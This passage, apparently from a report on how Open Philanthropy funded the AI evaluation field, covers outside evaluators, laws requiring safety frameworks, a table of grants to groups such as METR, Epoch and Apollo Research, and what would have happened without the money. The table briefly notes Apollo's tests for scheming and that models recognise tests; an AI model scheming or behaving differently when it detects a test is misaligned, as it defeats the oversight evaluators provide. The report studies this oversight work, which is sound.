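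Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or staff, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The last problem is the hardest to solve. METR can publish a damning report about Anthropic, but the terms don't oblige Anthropic to change its plans.

### What the law requires

Governments could make these arrangements compulsory, but so far they have mostly required developers to produce documents. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all draw on the companies' voluntary frameworks and call for leading developers to write and publish such a framework. California also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

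As passed in 2025, SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to hire any. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer that refuses access. These powers come closest to the funder's original hope, since a public body can demand a test and the company can't rewrite the rule, but their value depends on whether the Commission uses them.

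Laws that require companies to follow their own published frameworks give them a reason to publish undemanding ones. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, so regulators apparently do not hold it to the policy it rewrote in February 2026.

### How far the funder created the field

The grants on record for these cases total about $113 million, including the $25 million benchmark call and the awards for secure audits. Epoch received 42% of this total, almost twice the amount of the benchmark call.

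| Case | Money from the funder | Main product | Use so far | Main failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 benchmark call | $25 million | Benchmarks of AI agents | Government and company tests | Did not bring the two camps together |
| Cybench | $2.9 million to Stanford | 40 hacking tasks | US AISI and Anthropic | Saturated for leading models in about 18 months |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | Biology questions | US AISI | Far from real laboratory work |
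| TheAgentCompany | $0.5 million | 175 office tasks | Basis for another benchmark | No human scores |
| 2023 impacts call | $2 million | Expert panel and other research | Little on record | Paid for few experiments |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $16.5 million | Tournament, panel and ForecastBench | Helped inspire the benchmark call | Forecasters underestimated AI |
| Trials with programmers and novices | None on record | Estimates of AI's real help | Debate on productivity and biological risk | Slow, and too few people |
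| METR | None on record; $1.5 million to its parent | Time horizons and risk reports | AI companies and investors | Too few long tasks |
| Apollo Research | $3.7 million | Tests for scheming | AI companies | Models recognise tests |
| Epoch AI | $47.8 million | Data, index and FrontierMath | Governments, companies and the funder | OpenAI owned FrontierMath |
| 2025 evaluation call | $5.3 million on record | Cyberattack benchmark, in progress | None public | No published results yet |

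The $25 million that Open Philanthropy spent on benchmarks was about a fifth of the £100 million the British government announced in April 2023 for the taskforce that became UK AISI, although testing was only part of the taskforce's original job. It was more than twice the maximum of $10 million that Congress allowed the US institute for 2024. The difference in funding between the two institutes may help explain why the published Cybench and LAB-Bench results came from the US institute, while the British one could build its own tests.

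Among other donors, the Audacious Project gave METR about $17 million in 2024, and METR's later campaign raised $71 million. The developers have far more money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year. Only part of that will go to testing, but one year of either company's investment is eight times the size of the benchmark call.

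Some of the work probably would not exist without Open Philanthropy. The funder covered Apollo's entire first-year funding gap, provided nearly all of Epoch's known donations, and paid for a biology benchmark that had no obvious commercial buyer. ReplicatorBench, which tests whether agents can replicate past social science studies, probably would not exist without this funding either, since few companies would pay for such a test.

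In other cases the funder mainly made work happen sooner or on a larger scale. Much of the work on Cybench was probably under way before Stanford's grant arrived. TheAgentCompany appeared nine months before OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. The money for ARC helped Barnes's team when it had few other supporters.

Much of the field would have developed without Open Philanthropy's funding. Britain had set up its taskforce, METR had attracted other donors, and AI companies needed tests both to sell their products and to judge how dangerous those products were. Anthropic had also published its first if-then commitments before Open Philanthropy opened its call for benchmark proposals.

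Open Philanthropy did more for the supply of independent evaluators than for the tests themselves. Apollo and SecureBio, which now assess OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, both received its grants, and METR began inside an organisation that it funded. When the companies suddenly wanted outside evaluators in September 2026, credible groups were available. Seven months earlier, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had argued that broad external review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it.

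A list of grants also omits the influence of the funder's own people. Cotra wrote the 2023 call and then joined METR. Karnofsky helped invent the commitments that gave capability tests a purpose, and three years later he led the rewrite that removed Anthropic's pledge to pause.
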